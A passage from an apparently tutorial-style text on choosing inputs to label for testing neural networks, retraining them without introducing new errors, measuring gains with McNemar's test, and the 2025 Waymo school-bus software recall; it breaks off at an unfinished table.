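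Even some of these small differences are due to chance. Film reviews have only two classes, favourable and unfavourable, so DeepGini, entropy and the two simpler scores should all select the same reviews, and their APFD scores were identical. Yet after retraining on ordinary reviews, their leads over random selection ranged from 0.17 to 0.29 points, even averaged over 100 runs. A difference of a tenth of a point between two metrics in this study therefore means very little.

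### Fifteen metrics under the same conditions

Most studies test selection metrics for only one purpose, usually finding failures, and mostly on images. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 metrics for finding failures, estimating accuracy and choosing training data. They used 13 networks that read digits, steered cars, detected malicious Android apps or classified film reviews. Some test sets contained ordinary data, and others included inputs from changed conditions, which usually made up half of the set.

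This gave 30 settings, 22 for classification and eight for steering. Each metric selected suites of 50, 100, 150 and 200 inputs. Ten metrics applied to all the settings and five only to classification, which makes 10 × 30 × 4 + 5 × 22 × 4 = 1,640 scenarios.

The table shows six of the metrics, averaged over the classification settings. The suites contained 125 inputs on average. The last column shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on inputs left out of retraining.

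| Metric | Basis | Mispredictions found | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| DSA | Surprise | 105 | −0.28 |
| DeepGini | Uncertainty | 59 | +3.59 |
| Entropy | Uncertainty | 59 | +3.69 |
| GD | Diversity | 16 | +4.31 |
| KMNC | Coverage | 14 | +4.37 |
| PACE | Clustering | 13 | +4.15 |

DSA found more than seven times as many mispredictions as KMNC, but its suites were the worst for retraining. The three metrics in the table that found the fewest mispredictions produced the largest gains. Random selection found about 16 mispredictions, slightly more than KMNC.

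Selecting training data with KMNC was only slightly better than selecting it at random. Across all 30 settings, KMNC raised accuracy by 4.29 points and random selection by 4.04. Neither was consistently better, since in classification KMNC did better in at least ten settings and random selection in at least ten others. KMNC was also the slowest metric, taking over an hour on average to select 200 inputs from every setting of a dataset, whereas PACE took 39 seconds and random selection a fraction of a second. Zhang and colleagues recommend PACE for general use. Across the same 30 settings, PACE raised accuracy by 4.44 points and LSA by 4.46, so several quite different metrics did about equally well.

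Chance could easily produce differences of this size in a single setting. Malware detection has two classes, so DeepGini and entropy should rank apps identically. When half the apps came from Drebin, an older collection, the two metrics' suites contained the same number of mispredictions, but retraining on DeepGini's suites raised accuracy by 5.71 points and retraining on entropy's raised it by 3.45. Averaging over many settings evens out much of this variation, but a lead of 0.25 points is still weak evidence that KMNC is better than random selection.

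Metrics designed for retraining did no better. DAT, which selects uncertain inputs from familiar data and random ones from unfamiliar data, gained 4.01 points. MCP, which selects inputs near the boundaries between classes, gained 2.85. For steering, PACE and STD did best, each gaining about 5.2 points.

The number of labels also mattered. STD's average gain rose from 0.89 points with 50 inputs to 4.76 with 200, moving it from last place to first. The uncertainty and coverage metrics fell in the ranking as the suites grew. This may be because, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, a larger diverse set better represents the whole range of inputs. If only 50 very different inputs are chosen, most of them may be unusual.

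### Where the two studies disagree

In the replication study, DSA was consistently better than random selection for retraining, and KMNC was sometimes much worse. The 15-metric study found nearly the opposite, with DSA coming last and KMNC doing best in classification.

Part of the disagreement over KMNC may come from its settings. Weiss and Tonella divided each neuron's range into only two sections, because the 1,000 or 10,000 used in earlier work took too long. With so few sections, the metric can barely distinguish one input from another. Weiss and Tonella also selected a fifth of the available ordinary inputs, while Zhang and colleagues selected at most 200 from test sets of 5,614 to 25,000.

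Budget size does not explain the disagreement over DSA, though. In the one test Zhang and colleagues ran with larger suites, of 500 to 1,000 film reviews, DSA still lowered accuracy by 3.43 points, while random selection raised it by 4.5. KMNC also did badly there despite its good average, lowering accuracy by 0.18 points.

A more telling difference is how many failures DSA found. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 93% to 99% of the ordinary film reviews that DSA selected were mispredicted, about twice the share for DeepGini. In Weiss and Tonella's study, DSA ranked the same kind of review less well than DeepGini, with an APFD of 66% compared with 74%. The two versions of DSA probably differ in some important way, such as the layer they use or how they handle classes. Until someone finds the cause, Zhang and colleagues' result for DSA is better evidence about suites made up almost entirely of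 failures than about DSA itself.

### Why failures can be poor training data

Accuracy fell most in malware detection. When half the apps dated from 2019, every app that DSA selected was a misprediction, and retraining on them lowered accuracy by 27.9 points. Retraining on random suites, which contained about five mispredictions each, raised it by 0.76 points. For malware, the researchers retrained the network on the selected apps alone. Suppose a detector is right about 96% of apps, and engineers then train it only on apps from the other 4%. None of the training examples would reinforce its correct answers, so the weight changes that reduce the loss fastest may also reverse many of those answers.

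Mixing the failures with the original training data should limit this damage. But the four film-review networks were trained on both, and DSA's suites still lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews for three of them. A suite full of failures can do harm by changing the balance of the training data. For example, if most of the selected reviews are favourable ones that the network misclassified as unfavourable, retraining will make it more likely to classify any review as favourable. Some failures, such as sarcastic reviews, are also hard for people to judge. Their labels may be wrong, or may teach the network exceptions that apply to little else.

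The selected failures may also be nearly the same, and after the first 20 labels for one kind of failure, the next 100 may add little. On ordinary reviews, DSA's suites for the simplest network contained 123 mispredictions on average, but these fell into only two groups of similar failures. DAT's suites contained 34.5 mispredictions in 7.5 groups. Retraining on DSA's suites lowered accuracy by 2.45 points, while retraining on DAT's raised it by 0.55.

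Variety alone does not explain the results. In the test with larger suites, DSA and random selection both found fewer than three groups on average, yet retraining on DSA's inputs lowered accuracy, while retraining on the random ones raised it. The main difference was that about 80% of DSA's inputs were mispredictions, compared with 15% of the random ones. The correctly handled inputs may have helped preserve what the network already did well.

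A suite can also be unrepresentative without containing many failures. On the apps from 2018 and 2019, STD selected fewer than five mispredictions per suite, but retraining on its suites lowered accuracy by about 14 points. The network trained only on the selected apps, and the most varied ones may have represented ordinary apps as poorly as DSA's failures did.

### When there is little to gain

The benefit of retraining depended much more on the test data than on the metric. When half the digits were adversarial, retraining on random inputs raised LeNet-5's accuracy by 38 points. On ordinary digits, which it already classified accurately, the same network gained less than one point with every metric. The adversarial digits account for 1.7 points of KMNC's average gain of 4.37, so a company whose data have not shifted should expect gains much smaller than the averages.

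Zhang and colleagues say the gains were small because the network had already learned the ordinary data well, so the selected inputs gave it little new information. The suites were also tiny compared with the original training sets. For example, adding 200 digits to a set of 60,000 enlarges it by a third of one percent.

Retraining sometimes did harm even with random selection. Two of the four film-review networks lost about a point on ordinary reviews. One steering network became less accurate with all ten usable metrics, by between 0.45 and 2.38 points. Further training changes the weights whether or not the new inputs contain anything useful, and some of those changes can make a well-trained network worse.

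The gains on ordinary data also need some caution, because they may come partly from longer training rather than from the new inputs. LeNet-1, the smallest digit reader, gained between 3.4 and 4.1 points with each of the 15 metrics, including those that found only a handful of mispredictions. Fifty to 200 new pictures are unlikely to have had such a large and uniform effect. The network was probably undertrained and benefited from more training on its old data. Zhang and colleagues compare each retrained network with the original, so their figures combine the two effects. Engineers can separate them by giving a second copy of the network the same amount of extra training without the new inputs.

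### Grouping failures into faults

The number of faults is a better target than the number of mispredictions, and engineers can estimate it by grouping similar mispredictions. To form the groups, Zhang and colleagues first turned each misprediction into a list of features with an already trained network, using ResNet-50 for pictures, the language model RoBERTa for reviews and a malware detector for apps. They then compressed the lists with UMAP, which is designed to keep similar items close together. Finally, they applied DBSCAN, which treats dense regions as clusters and leaves out isolated points.

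The clusters depend heavily on these choices. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, is high when items are close to others in their own cluster and far from those in other clusters. For film reviews it was 0.91 with RoBERTa and 0.16 with BERT, a similar language model. A high score shows that the clusters are well separated, but not that each one has a single cause.

The strongest evidence that the clusters are useful comes from the experiment in which Zhang and colleagues retrained networks on one cluster at a time. The table gives the average rise in accuracy, in percentage points, for steering and malware as well as for digits and film reviews.

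| Data | Same cluster | Other clusters |
|---|---:|---:|
| Handwritten digits | 67 | 21 |
| Steering | 87 | 19 |
| Android malware | 81 | 32 |
| Film reviews | 79 | 16 |

This is direct evidence that the choice of inputs affects which errors retraining fixes. In the classification tasks, accuracy on a cluster of mispredictions starts at zero, so the figures are also the shares of errors corrected. A team that retrained and tested on only one kind of failure could see excellent results while most other errors remained.

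Some clusters were more distinct than others. Retraining on one film-review cluster corrected 98% of the unseen errors in it and 13% of those in other clusters, while for another, the figures were 56% and 23%. Retraining on one malware cluster corrected 42% of the errors in the other clusters, so these failures probably shared causes. The experiment measured only inputs that the network had got wrong, so it does not show how many correct answers each targeted repair broke. A network could correct most of the errors in a cluster simply by choosing one class more often.

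Published cluster counts also need careful reading. In one of the malware settings, Zhang and colleagues list an average of 5.25 clusters for STD, even though its suites contained no mispredictions. A cluster must contain at least one misprediction, so that row must contain an error.

Engineers must label some inputs before they can form these groups, because they need to know which answers were wrong. At the post office, they could label a few hundred varied pictures, group the mispredictions and find that one group is barred sevens. They could then search the logs for pictures with similar features and spend much of the remaining budget on those. This search would also find barred sevens that the network had confidently misread, which DeepGini would rank near the bottom.

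### The newest metrics

Researchers continue to propose metrics, mostly to find failures earlier. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces NCIP, which measures how much the finished network's probabilities for an input differ from those of copies saved during training. If a copy gave two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the finished network gives 0.9 and 0.1, the difference is half of 0.3 + 0.3, or 0.3. NCIP averages these differences over about 30 copies and combines the result with the gap between the finished network's two highest probabilities. An input ranks high if the network's answer kept changing during training and its final decision was close.

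Liu and colleagues fine-tuned networks on the 20% of inputs that each metric ranked highest. They report average improvements of 1.52% to 5.94% with NCIP, but describe these in one place as gains in accuracy after retraining and in the summary as NCIP's lead over other metrics. The second would be a far stronger result, and a surprising one, because 20% is a large share of the inputs. One of the networks misclassified fewer than 5% of its test pictures, so any good metric could include most of its errors in the top 20%, and the selected sets would overlap a great deal.

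The method also needs copies of the network saved during training, which a company that bought its network may not have. The method's advantage in finding failures was often small. For the same network, NCIP scored 0.952 and DeepGini 0.942 on a measure of ranking quality whose maximum is 1.

*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses confident errors. Its metric, DuFP, combines two scores based on the training examples that produce the most similar activity inside the network to a new input. The first score is high if another class is nearly as plausible as the predicted one. The second is high if few training examples of the predicted class are nearby, as might happen when a barred seven is read as a 2. DuFP ranked failures better than any other metric tested in 14 of 18 cases and came second in the other four.

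But Li and colleagues report no retraining experiment, and DSA's results show why good ranking is no substitute for one. They also found that other recent methods had no consistent advantage over simple uncertainty scores, though they usually needed more information and computing time. Four years earlier, Weiss and Tonella had found no consistent advantage for DeepGini either. *RiskBlend* instead ranks inputs that an update may have broken. Srinivasan and Raphael tested it on classifiers for tabular data, such as decision trees, not on deep networks.

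All of this evidence comes from fairly small systems. The largest network in the 15-metric study had about 19 million weights and most had fewer than three million, while large language models have billions. The datasets are also clean and already labelled, so the researchers did not have to deal with labellers who disagreed or inputs that made no sense. With real logs, choosing inputs by a metric that gives strange ones high scores might use much of the budget on blank or damaged pictures.

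Results vary so much between studies that engineers have good reason to run their own comparison before relying on any metric. They could spend half the labelling budget on inputs chosen by the metric and half on random inputs, retrain a copy of the network on each half, and compare the two copies on held-out data. The random half is useful even if the metric's choices work better, because it also gives a fair estimate of how often the current network fails.

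## Retraining and checking for new errors

The post office engineers now have 200 labelled pictures of barred sevens. Before training on them, they have to decide whether to mix in the 60,000 pictures from the original training set, whether to start from the current weights or from scratch, and how much the new pictures should count.

### Forgetting and replay

Training on the barred sevens alone would correct them fastest, but errors on other digits would not raise the loss, so training would not stop them from building up. In the extreme case, a network that answers "7" to every image would get a perfect score on this training set. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when a network loses earlier abilities in this way.

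The usual remedy is replay, which means including old examples in every batch. The engineers then minimise

L(w) = (1 − r) L_old(w) + r L_new(w)

where L_old and L_new are the average losses on old and new pictures, and r is the share of each batch that is new. The first term limits the damage to ordinary digits.

The choice of r matters. If the engineers add the 200 pictures to the 60,000 and draw batches of 64 at random, r is about 0.3%. Only about one batch in five contains a barred seven, and the network may hardly improve on them. If they set r to 25%, every batch contains 16 new pictures and 48 old ones, and each new picture appears 100 times as often as each old one. The network may memorise the 200 pictures, along with any wrong labels among them. The share of sevens in training also rises from about 10% to 32.5%, which makes the network more likely to read ambiguous pictures as sevens.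 Adding new pictures of the other digits would reduce this bias.

If the company can keep only 1,000 old pictures, they may not include an unusual style of 4, and in that case replay will not keep the network from forgetting that style.

### New inputs alone or a mixture

Zhang and colleagues compared retraining on selected inputs alone with retraining on a mixture of those inputs and the original training data, for both steering and malware detection. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over suite sizes and selection metrics. For steering, accuracy means 100% minus a measure of the typical error in the angle.

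| Test data | New inputs alone | Mixture |
|---|---:|---:|
| Steering, all eight settings | +1.67 | +3.73 |
| Steering, without the adversarial setting | +0.78 | +0.27 |
| Malware, all seven settings | +1.09 | +0.14 |

On steering, the mixture beat the new inputs alone by an average of 2.06 points. The paper's summary gives the lead as 3.06, but its detailed results support the smaller figure. The lead comes from one setting, in which half the images were adversarial. There, the mixture raised accuracy by 27.9 points and the new inputs alone raised it by 7.9. In the other seven settings, training on the new inputs alone was better by half a point on average. These results therefore don't show that mixing is generally better for images.

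The malware result is smaller but more consistent. Training on the new apps alone was better than training on a mixture of old and new apps by 0.95 points on average, and in 25 of the 28 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is due to the form of the data. The detector receives each app as a list of 10,000 yes-or-no features, about 99% of them "no", and changing a few features can reverse the right answer. Training on the new apps alone may help the network concentrate on those few. Alternatively, more training on the old apps may have done some harm, because the mixture lowered accuracy even on ordinary apps, 99.2% of which the networks already classified correctly.

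Neither explanation makes it safe to leave out the old data, because training on new apps alone did great harm when the network had mispredicted every selected app. LeNet-5 is small enough that the engineers can try both approaches, with several values of r, and compare the results on validation data.

### Current weights or a fresh start

Starting from the current weights takes less computation than training from scratch, and it might preserve more of the old version's behaviour. Yan and colleagues tested this on ImageNet. They trained an image network on half the pictures in each class, then trained two new versions on all the pictures, one from scratch and one from the old weights.

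| Start | Error of old version | Error of new version | Negative flip rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| From scratch | 28.58% | 23.65% | 3.98% |
| From the old weights | 28.58% | 24.92% | 3.28% |

Fine-tuning introduced fewer new errors than training from scratch (328 versus 398 per 10,000 pictures), but it also improved accuracy less. The relative rate, which compares the new errors with those expected from an unrelated network of equal accuracy, was 18.4% for fine-tuning and 19.5% for training from scratch. By that measure, starting from the old weights did very little to prevent new errors.

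Training from scratch has an advantage over fine-tuning when the old training data contained mistakes. Suppose engineers discover that someone labelled several hundred ones as sevens. If they correct the labels and fine-tune, the network starts from weights learned from the wrong labels and may keep some of their effects. Training from scratch on the corrected data avoids this.

### Why a more accurate version makes new errors

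A gain in accuracy measures only the difference between corrections and new errors. When Yan and colleagues replaced a small image network with a larger one, accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points. Of all the pictures, the larger network corrected the smaller one's errors on about 9.3% and made new errors on 4.9%.

Many different sets of weights fit the same training data about equally well. Networks with these weights agree on clear inputs, but chance events in training, such as the order of the examples, help determine which doubtful inputs each network gets right. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021), Xie, Lai and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT twice, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes these chance events. On four language tasks, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, but 2.3% to 4.2% of the test examples became newly wrong, a share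 called the negative flip rate. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) reports the same effect in tasks where the output has several connected parts, with a negative flip rate of at least 1.55% from a new seed alone. In some of the paper's updates, the old version had not made about three in ten of the new version's errors.

A new model can introduce many errors even when its overall accuracy improves. Xie and colleagues replaced BERT with a version three times its size on the task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Accuracy rose by 0.35 points, but the negative flip rate, the share of all examples that the old model got right and the new one got wrong, was 2.82%, eight times the gain in accuracy.

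These new errors can be concentrated in one kind of input. Xie and colleagues also wrote templates that each generated 500 sentence pairs to test one point of language, and found that a model usually passed or failed nearly all the pairs from a template. One copy of the larger model failed 90% of a test on active and passive sentences, while the old model had failed only 0.1%. The update would have been far worse for a user whose work depended on such sentences, even though average accuracy had improved.

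### Training the new version to keep correct answers

The obvious way to reduce negative flips is to give extra weight to training examples that the old version got right. Yan and colleagues tried this and it helped only a little. Their better method, focal distillation, uses the old version's scores as well as the correct labels. For each training picture, it minimises

−log p_new(y | x) + ½(1 + 5c) ‖z_new(x) − z_old(x)‖²

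The first term is the ordinary loss. In the second, z_new(x) and z_old(x) are the new and old versions' lists of raw class scores, before the networks convert them into probabilities, and c is 1 if the old version classified the picture correctly and 0 otherwise. For example, if the old scores for two classes are 4 and 1 and the new ones are 3 and 2, half the squared distance is 1, so the penalty is 6 if the old version was right and 1 if it was wrong.

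Yan and colleagues tested the method on two networks of the same design trained on ImageNet. The old network had an error of 30.24%.

| Training of the new version | Error | Negative flip rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Extra weight on pictures the old version got right | 29.34% | 5.72% |
| Equal penalty on all pictures (ordinary distillation) | 31.12% | 3.90% |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% |

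Focal distillation removed almost two-thirds of the new errors and lowered accuracy by 0.18 points. But the result depends on the weights in the formula. Raising one weight from 5 to 20 increased the error rate to 33.55% and the negative flip rate to 6.94%, both worse than with ordinary training. Dropping the penalty on pictures that the old version got wrong also removed most of the benefit.

The method sacrificed more accuracy when the new network was larger. Its best variant reduced the negative flip rate from 4.89% to 2.90%, but gave up about half a point of the 4.4-point gain in accuracy. For every 10,000 pictures, this is about 200 fewer new errors but about 50 more errors overall. The tradeoff makes sense where people have learned to rely on the old version's correct answers, but is harder to justify where a new error does no more harm than any other.

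Focal distillation did little when the update added new classes. When Yan and colleagues extended a network from 500 classes to 1,000, it newly misclassified about 8% of the pictures from the original classes, and focal distillation lowered this only to about 7%. Some of these errors are hard to avoid, since a picture that was clearly a dog among 500 classes may also resemble a newly added breed. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) tries to preserve the separation between the original classes when new ones are added.

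Distillation can also hinder repairs. The old version reads barred sevens as twos, so a penalty that keeps the new version close to it encourages the same mistake. The engineers could drop the penalty for the 200 new pictures and keep it for the rest.

### Averaging several networks

Engineers can also reduce new errors without using the old version, by training several networks and averaging their outputs, which partly cancels out the peculiarities of each network. When Yan and colleagues used 16 networks for both the old and the new version, the negative flip rate fell to 1.70%, and the error was about four points lower than with single networks. This requires running 16 networks for every picture.

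Two methods get some of this benefit while running only one network. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) averages the weights of several new networks into one, and finds that this reduces new errors as much as averaging their outputs. Xie and colleagues trained 20 copies of a model and kept the one whose disagreements with the others were least harmful. In paraphrase recognition, its negative flip rate was 2.8%, compared with 4.3% for an average copy, and it was also more accurate. They rightly chose the copy on one half of the data and measured it on the other, but each half contained only about 200 examples.

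On seven language tasks, Xie and colleagues compared a vote among five models with distillation from the old one:

| Update | Method | Accuracy | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| BERT to another copy of BERT | Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.08% | 4.31% |
| | Distillation | 85.81% | 2.99% |
| | Vote of five models | 85.37% | 1.90% |
| BERT to the larger BERT | Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.06% | 4.57% |
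| | Distillation | 87.33% | 2.91% |
| | Vote of five models | 86.74% | 3.63% |

Here, both methods raised average accuracy, so compatibility does not seem to have reduced it. But the distilled models also trained for longer, and the averages depend heavily on the smallest task, which had about 300 test examples and accounts for almost 60% of distillation's improvement in the update to the larger model. On one of the bigger tasks, distillation between two copies of BERT increased new errors from 3.56% to 4.32%. Distillation also almost eliminated the failures on active and passive sentences in the model described above, but it raised new errors on another template from 12.5% of cases to 99.9%.

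### Updates of large language models

Companies often adapt a large language model to their own task by training a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. When the supplier releases a new model, they have to train the adapter again, and answers that used to be right may become wrong. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a second adapter that learns from both versions. For each word or part of a word in the training text, this adapter is trained to match the new version's probabilities more closely if it currently predicts the text correctly, and the old version's if it doesn't.

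For an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, the method reduced the negative flip rate from 10.27% to 6.10% on a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts, and accuracy rose from 72.91% to 79.53%. Some of the reduction in new errors must come from this higher accuracy, because a model that makes fewer errors overall tends to make fewer new ones. The relative rate fell by a fifth, from about 52% to 41%, while the plain rate fell by two-fifths. The method was less useful when the old model was poor. In one update on school mathematics, the old model answered only 3.4% of the questions correctly, and learning from it lowered the new version's accuracy by three percentage points and barely reduced new errors.

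More recent models still have the problem. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. On 3,000 difficult multiple-choice questions, Qwen3 was 2.1 points more accurate than Qwen2.5, but it got 365 questions wrong that the older model had answered correctly, so it must have corrected about 430. Those 365 questions are 12.2% of the total and 29.3% of the ones the older model got right, which is the rate Sheng and Lu report. On simple school mathematics, where both models were very accurate, Qwen3 got only 31 wrong of the 1,196 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. Lucky guesses may explain part of the difference, since the older model answered only about 42% of the difficult questions correctly, and the newer model can easily miss a question that the older one guessed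 right.

Sheng and Lu also looked for warning signs they could use to decide which risky questions to send back to the old model. No single sign worked best across tasks and updates. In three cases they sent 10% of inputs to the old model, and only one showed a clear gain. That gain was 1.8 points on 164 programming problems, or about three problems, and they had picked the sign after seeing the results. Going back to the old model can also bring back errors that the new one had fixed.

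An update can make a model worse at a particular job. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) gave successive models the same instructions for grading how well a text answers a search query. With one set of instructions, GPT-4o mini matched the human grade exactly in 55.8% of cases and its successor, GPT-5 mini, in 35.6%. With a different set, the newer model did better, 45.1% to 39.0%. Human graders can reasonably differ by one grade, so not every lost match is a serious mistake. But a company that has tuned its instructions to one version can't assume they will work as well with the next.

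### Is the gain more than chance?

In the example with 10,000 held-out inputs, the new version corrected 40 errors and made 25 new ones, so accuracy rose from 97.00% to 97.15%. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, is designed for such paired results. It ignores the 9,935 inputs on which both versions were right or both were wrong, because they say nothing about which version is better. If the versions were equally accurate, each of the other 65 inputs would be as likely to be a correction as a new error, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is

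χ² = (40 − 25)² / (40 + 25) = 225 / 65 ≈ 3.46

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06. Two equally accurate versions would therefore produce a difference at least this large about 6% of the time. A more cautious form of the test subtracts one from the difference before squaring it and gives about 0.08. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the gain may be chance.

The number of changed answers matters as much as the gain. If the new version had corrected 400 errors and made 385 new ones, accuracy would have risen by the same 0.15 points, but the statistic would be only 225/785, or 0.29, and the p-value about 0.59. Comparing the two accuracy figures as though they came from separate sets of inputs would also be wrong, because it ignores the fact that both versions answered the same questions. For the original example, that comparison gives a p-value of about 0.5.

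Although the gain is uncertain, retraining did introduce 25 new errors, on inputs the model got right before. On another 10,000 inputs of the same kind, the expected number of new errors could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 37.

The engineers can learn more by looking at which predictions changed. Suppose they had marked all the barred sevens in the held-out data beforehand, and 38 of the 40 corrections were barred sevens, with no new errors on barred sevens. McNemar's test on the barred sevens alone would give a statistic of 38, which is very strong evidence that the repair worked. They would still have to decide whether it was worth 25 new errors elsewhere. If they instead searched the results for a group that had improved, they would probably find one by chance.

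### Why a used test stops measuring

Suppose a network misreads 30 of 1,000 test pictures, and engineers train it on those 30 until it reads them correctly. If it still reads the other 970 correctly, its score on the same test rises from 97% to 100%, whether it has learned to read similar pictures or only memorised the 30. Letting information from the test into training in this way is called data leakage. Zhang and colleagues avoided it by excluding the inputs they used for retraining when they tested the retrained network.

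Removing exact copies is often not enough, because two frames taken a tenth of a second apart on the same drive are almost the same picture. One person's barred sevens also look alike, so if some are in the training data and others in the test data, the network can do well on the test by learning that person's handwriting. Engineers should therefore divide the data by writer or by drive instead of by picture.

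A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use, even if nobody trains on it. If the engineers try 20 settings and keep the version with the best score, they partly select for luck. Suppose all 20 versions are as accurate as the old one, and each changes 65 of the 10,000 answers between right and wrong at random. The net gain of a single version would typically be within 8 inputs of zero, but the best of the 20 would show a gain of about 15, the same as in the example, through luck alone.

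The problem gets worse when each choice builds on earlier results. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *The Reusable Holdout* with random labels, which no classifier can predict with better than 50% accuracy on new data. An analyst who repeatedly used a held-out set to choose which features to include obtained a classifier that scored over 60% on that same set. Their remedy is to put a program between the analyst and the held-out data. The program returns the training score unless the held-out score differs from it by more than a threshold, in which case it returns the held-out score with a little random noise. Each returned score reveals less about the held-out examples, so the analyst can safely request many more.

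In practice, the wear may be slower than this experiment suggests. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected a new ImageNet test set after researchers had been comparing networks on the old one for years. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new pictures, but the order of the networks hardly changed, and the better ones led by slightly more than before. If researchers had tuned their networks to the old test set, the most recent networks should have lost much of their lead. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the pictures that people had labelled most consistently, accuracy was a little higher than on the old set.

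This is good evidence that comparing overall scores does less damage than theory allows. One likely reason is that networks make many of the same errors, so 20 versions offer far fewer than 20 independent chances to score well by luck. But repair fits the network to the test set much more directly than choosing the version with the best score does, because the post office engineers look at individual failures, collect more pictures like them and train on those.

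### A checking procedure

The engineers can avoid most of these problems by using each set of labelled pictures for one purpose and deciding in advance what to do with it afterwards.

| Set | Use during a round | After the round |
|---|---|---|
| Repair set | Train on it | Add it to the training data |
| Validation set | Compare settings and versions | Replace part of it |
| Final test set | Test the chosen version once | Use it for validation or training |
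| Regression suite | Check every version for known failures | Add newly discovered failures |

The engineers keep a permanent regression suite containing examples of every fault they have repaired, ordinary inputs, and cases where an error would be especially harmful. They should never train on it, so its barred sevens must come from different people than the ones in the repair set do. They should also set a separate limit for each group of inputs, because an average could hide a complete failure in one group, like the one on active and passive sentences. Passing the suite shows only that known failures have not returned.

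To estimate accuracy, the engineers need a fresh random sample from recent logs. It would show the effect of any distribution shift, and no earlier decision could have depended on it. Labelling 10,000 pictures in every round would be expensive, but checking for new errors takes far fewer labels. A new error can occur only where the two versions give different answers, and the engineers can find those pictures without labels by running both versions. In the example, the versions disagree on the 65 changed pictures and on some of the 260 that both got wrong. Labelling at most 325 pictures would therefore be enough to find every new error and run McNemar's test.

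If there are still too many disagreements to label, the engineers can rank them. *RiskBlend*, which Srinivasan and Raphael tested on tabular data, prioritises inputs if their predicted probability changed a lot or crossed the decision boundary, if their neighbours in the training data changed, or if they resemble new errors found in validation data. In all 80 combinations of dataset, classifier and type of update, it found new errors earlier on average than the other methods. Some of those methods, such as DeepGini, use only one version of the model, so they could not use the change between versions, which was the most informative clue.

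Before they open the final test set, the engineers should write down which results would stop a release, such as more than two newly misread postcodes in the regression suite or a negative flip rate above 0.2%. The example version, with 25 new errors in 10,000, would exceed the second limit. The engineers could then try focal distillation or a smaller share of new pictures, but they would need a new final test set to judge the result.

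## Retraining in road vehicles and medical devices

The post office engineers set their own limits for a release, and few outsiders would learn whether a repair had worked. Makers of driverless cars and medical devices answer to regulators, who publish some of the records. In the United States, the road-safety regulator mostly acts after software has failed on the road, while the medical device regulator can approve a maker's retraining procedure in advance.

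### An update that made cars pass school buses

Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and they must remain stopped. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it and down its left side while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on October 17. The agency thought earlier incidents were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

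Waymo explained the problem in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which it filed with NHTSA in December 2025. Its software had long included a feature to keep cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, which most cars received in mid-September, changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and moved it on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo says the feature had not caused this with the old predictions, so the update had introduced a new error, much like a negative flip.

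Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On October 30, a safety committee approved a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it in stages between November 5 and 17, and finished updating all 3,067 affected cars eight weeks after the first known event, which was also on September 22.

Waymo announced the recall later, on December 5, and said that its recent fixes were sufficient, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported. The recall changed nothing on the cars, which had all received the remedy by then. The recall report describes only one attempt at repair, although the school district in Austin, Texas, later complained of violations after both the November update and the December recall.

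### A rule or retraining?

Waymo said the updated software no longer puts keeping out of other vehicles' way ahead of staying stopped for a school bus. The same release included unspecified "other enhancements" to behaviour around buses. To make the school bus change, engineers could have added a rule that holds the car in place while the lights flash, retrained the model that predicts other road users, or retrained the driving model with a larger penalty for passing a bus. The wording and the speed of the hotfix fit a rule slightly better, but the recall report doesn't contain enough detail to determine which method they used.

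A rule works only when the software has recognised the bus and its signals. Retraining on more pictures of buses might improve recognition, but it could also cause new errors elsewhere. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on December 3, the regulator NHTSA asked Waymo for a detailed description of every relevant change since March 2020, the reason for it, and the software versions before and after.

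Before it had finished repairs for two recalls in 2026, Waymo used interim remedies that did not require retraining. In its notice of the first recall, NHTSA explained that Waymo's cars could slow down for a flooded stretch of fast road and then drive into the water. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. The second recall was for cars that could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed. NHTSA recorded that Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed new software.

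Austin's school district had asked for a similar restriction. In a letter of November 20, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), it demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused. It would have lost rides at busy times, but the restriction would have protected children from faults that nobody had diagnosed yet.

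### Incidents after the update

Austin has an unusually good record of these incidents because all 519 of its school buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles. A contractor screens the film, and the district's police decide which cases are violations. The district and Waymo nevertheless published different counts:

| Source | Period | Count |
|---|---|---:|
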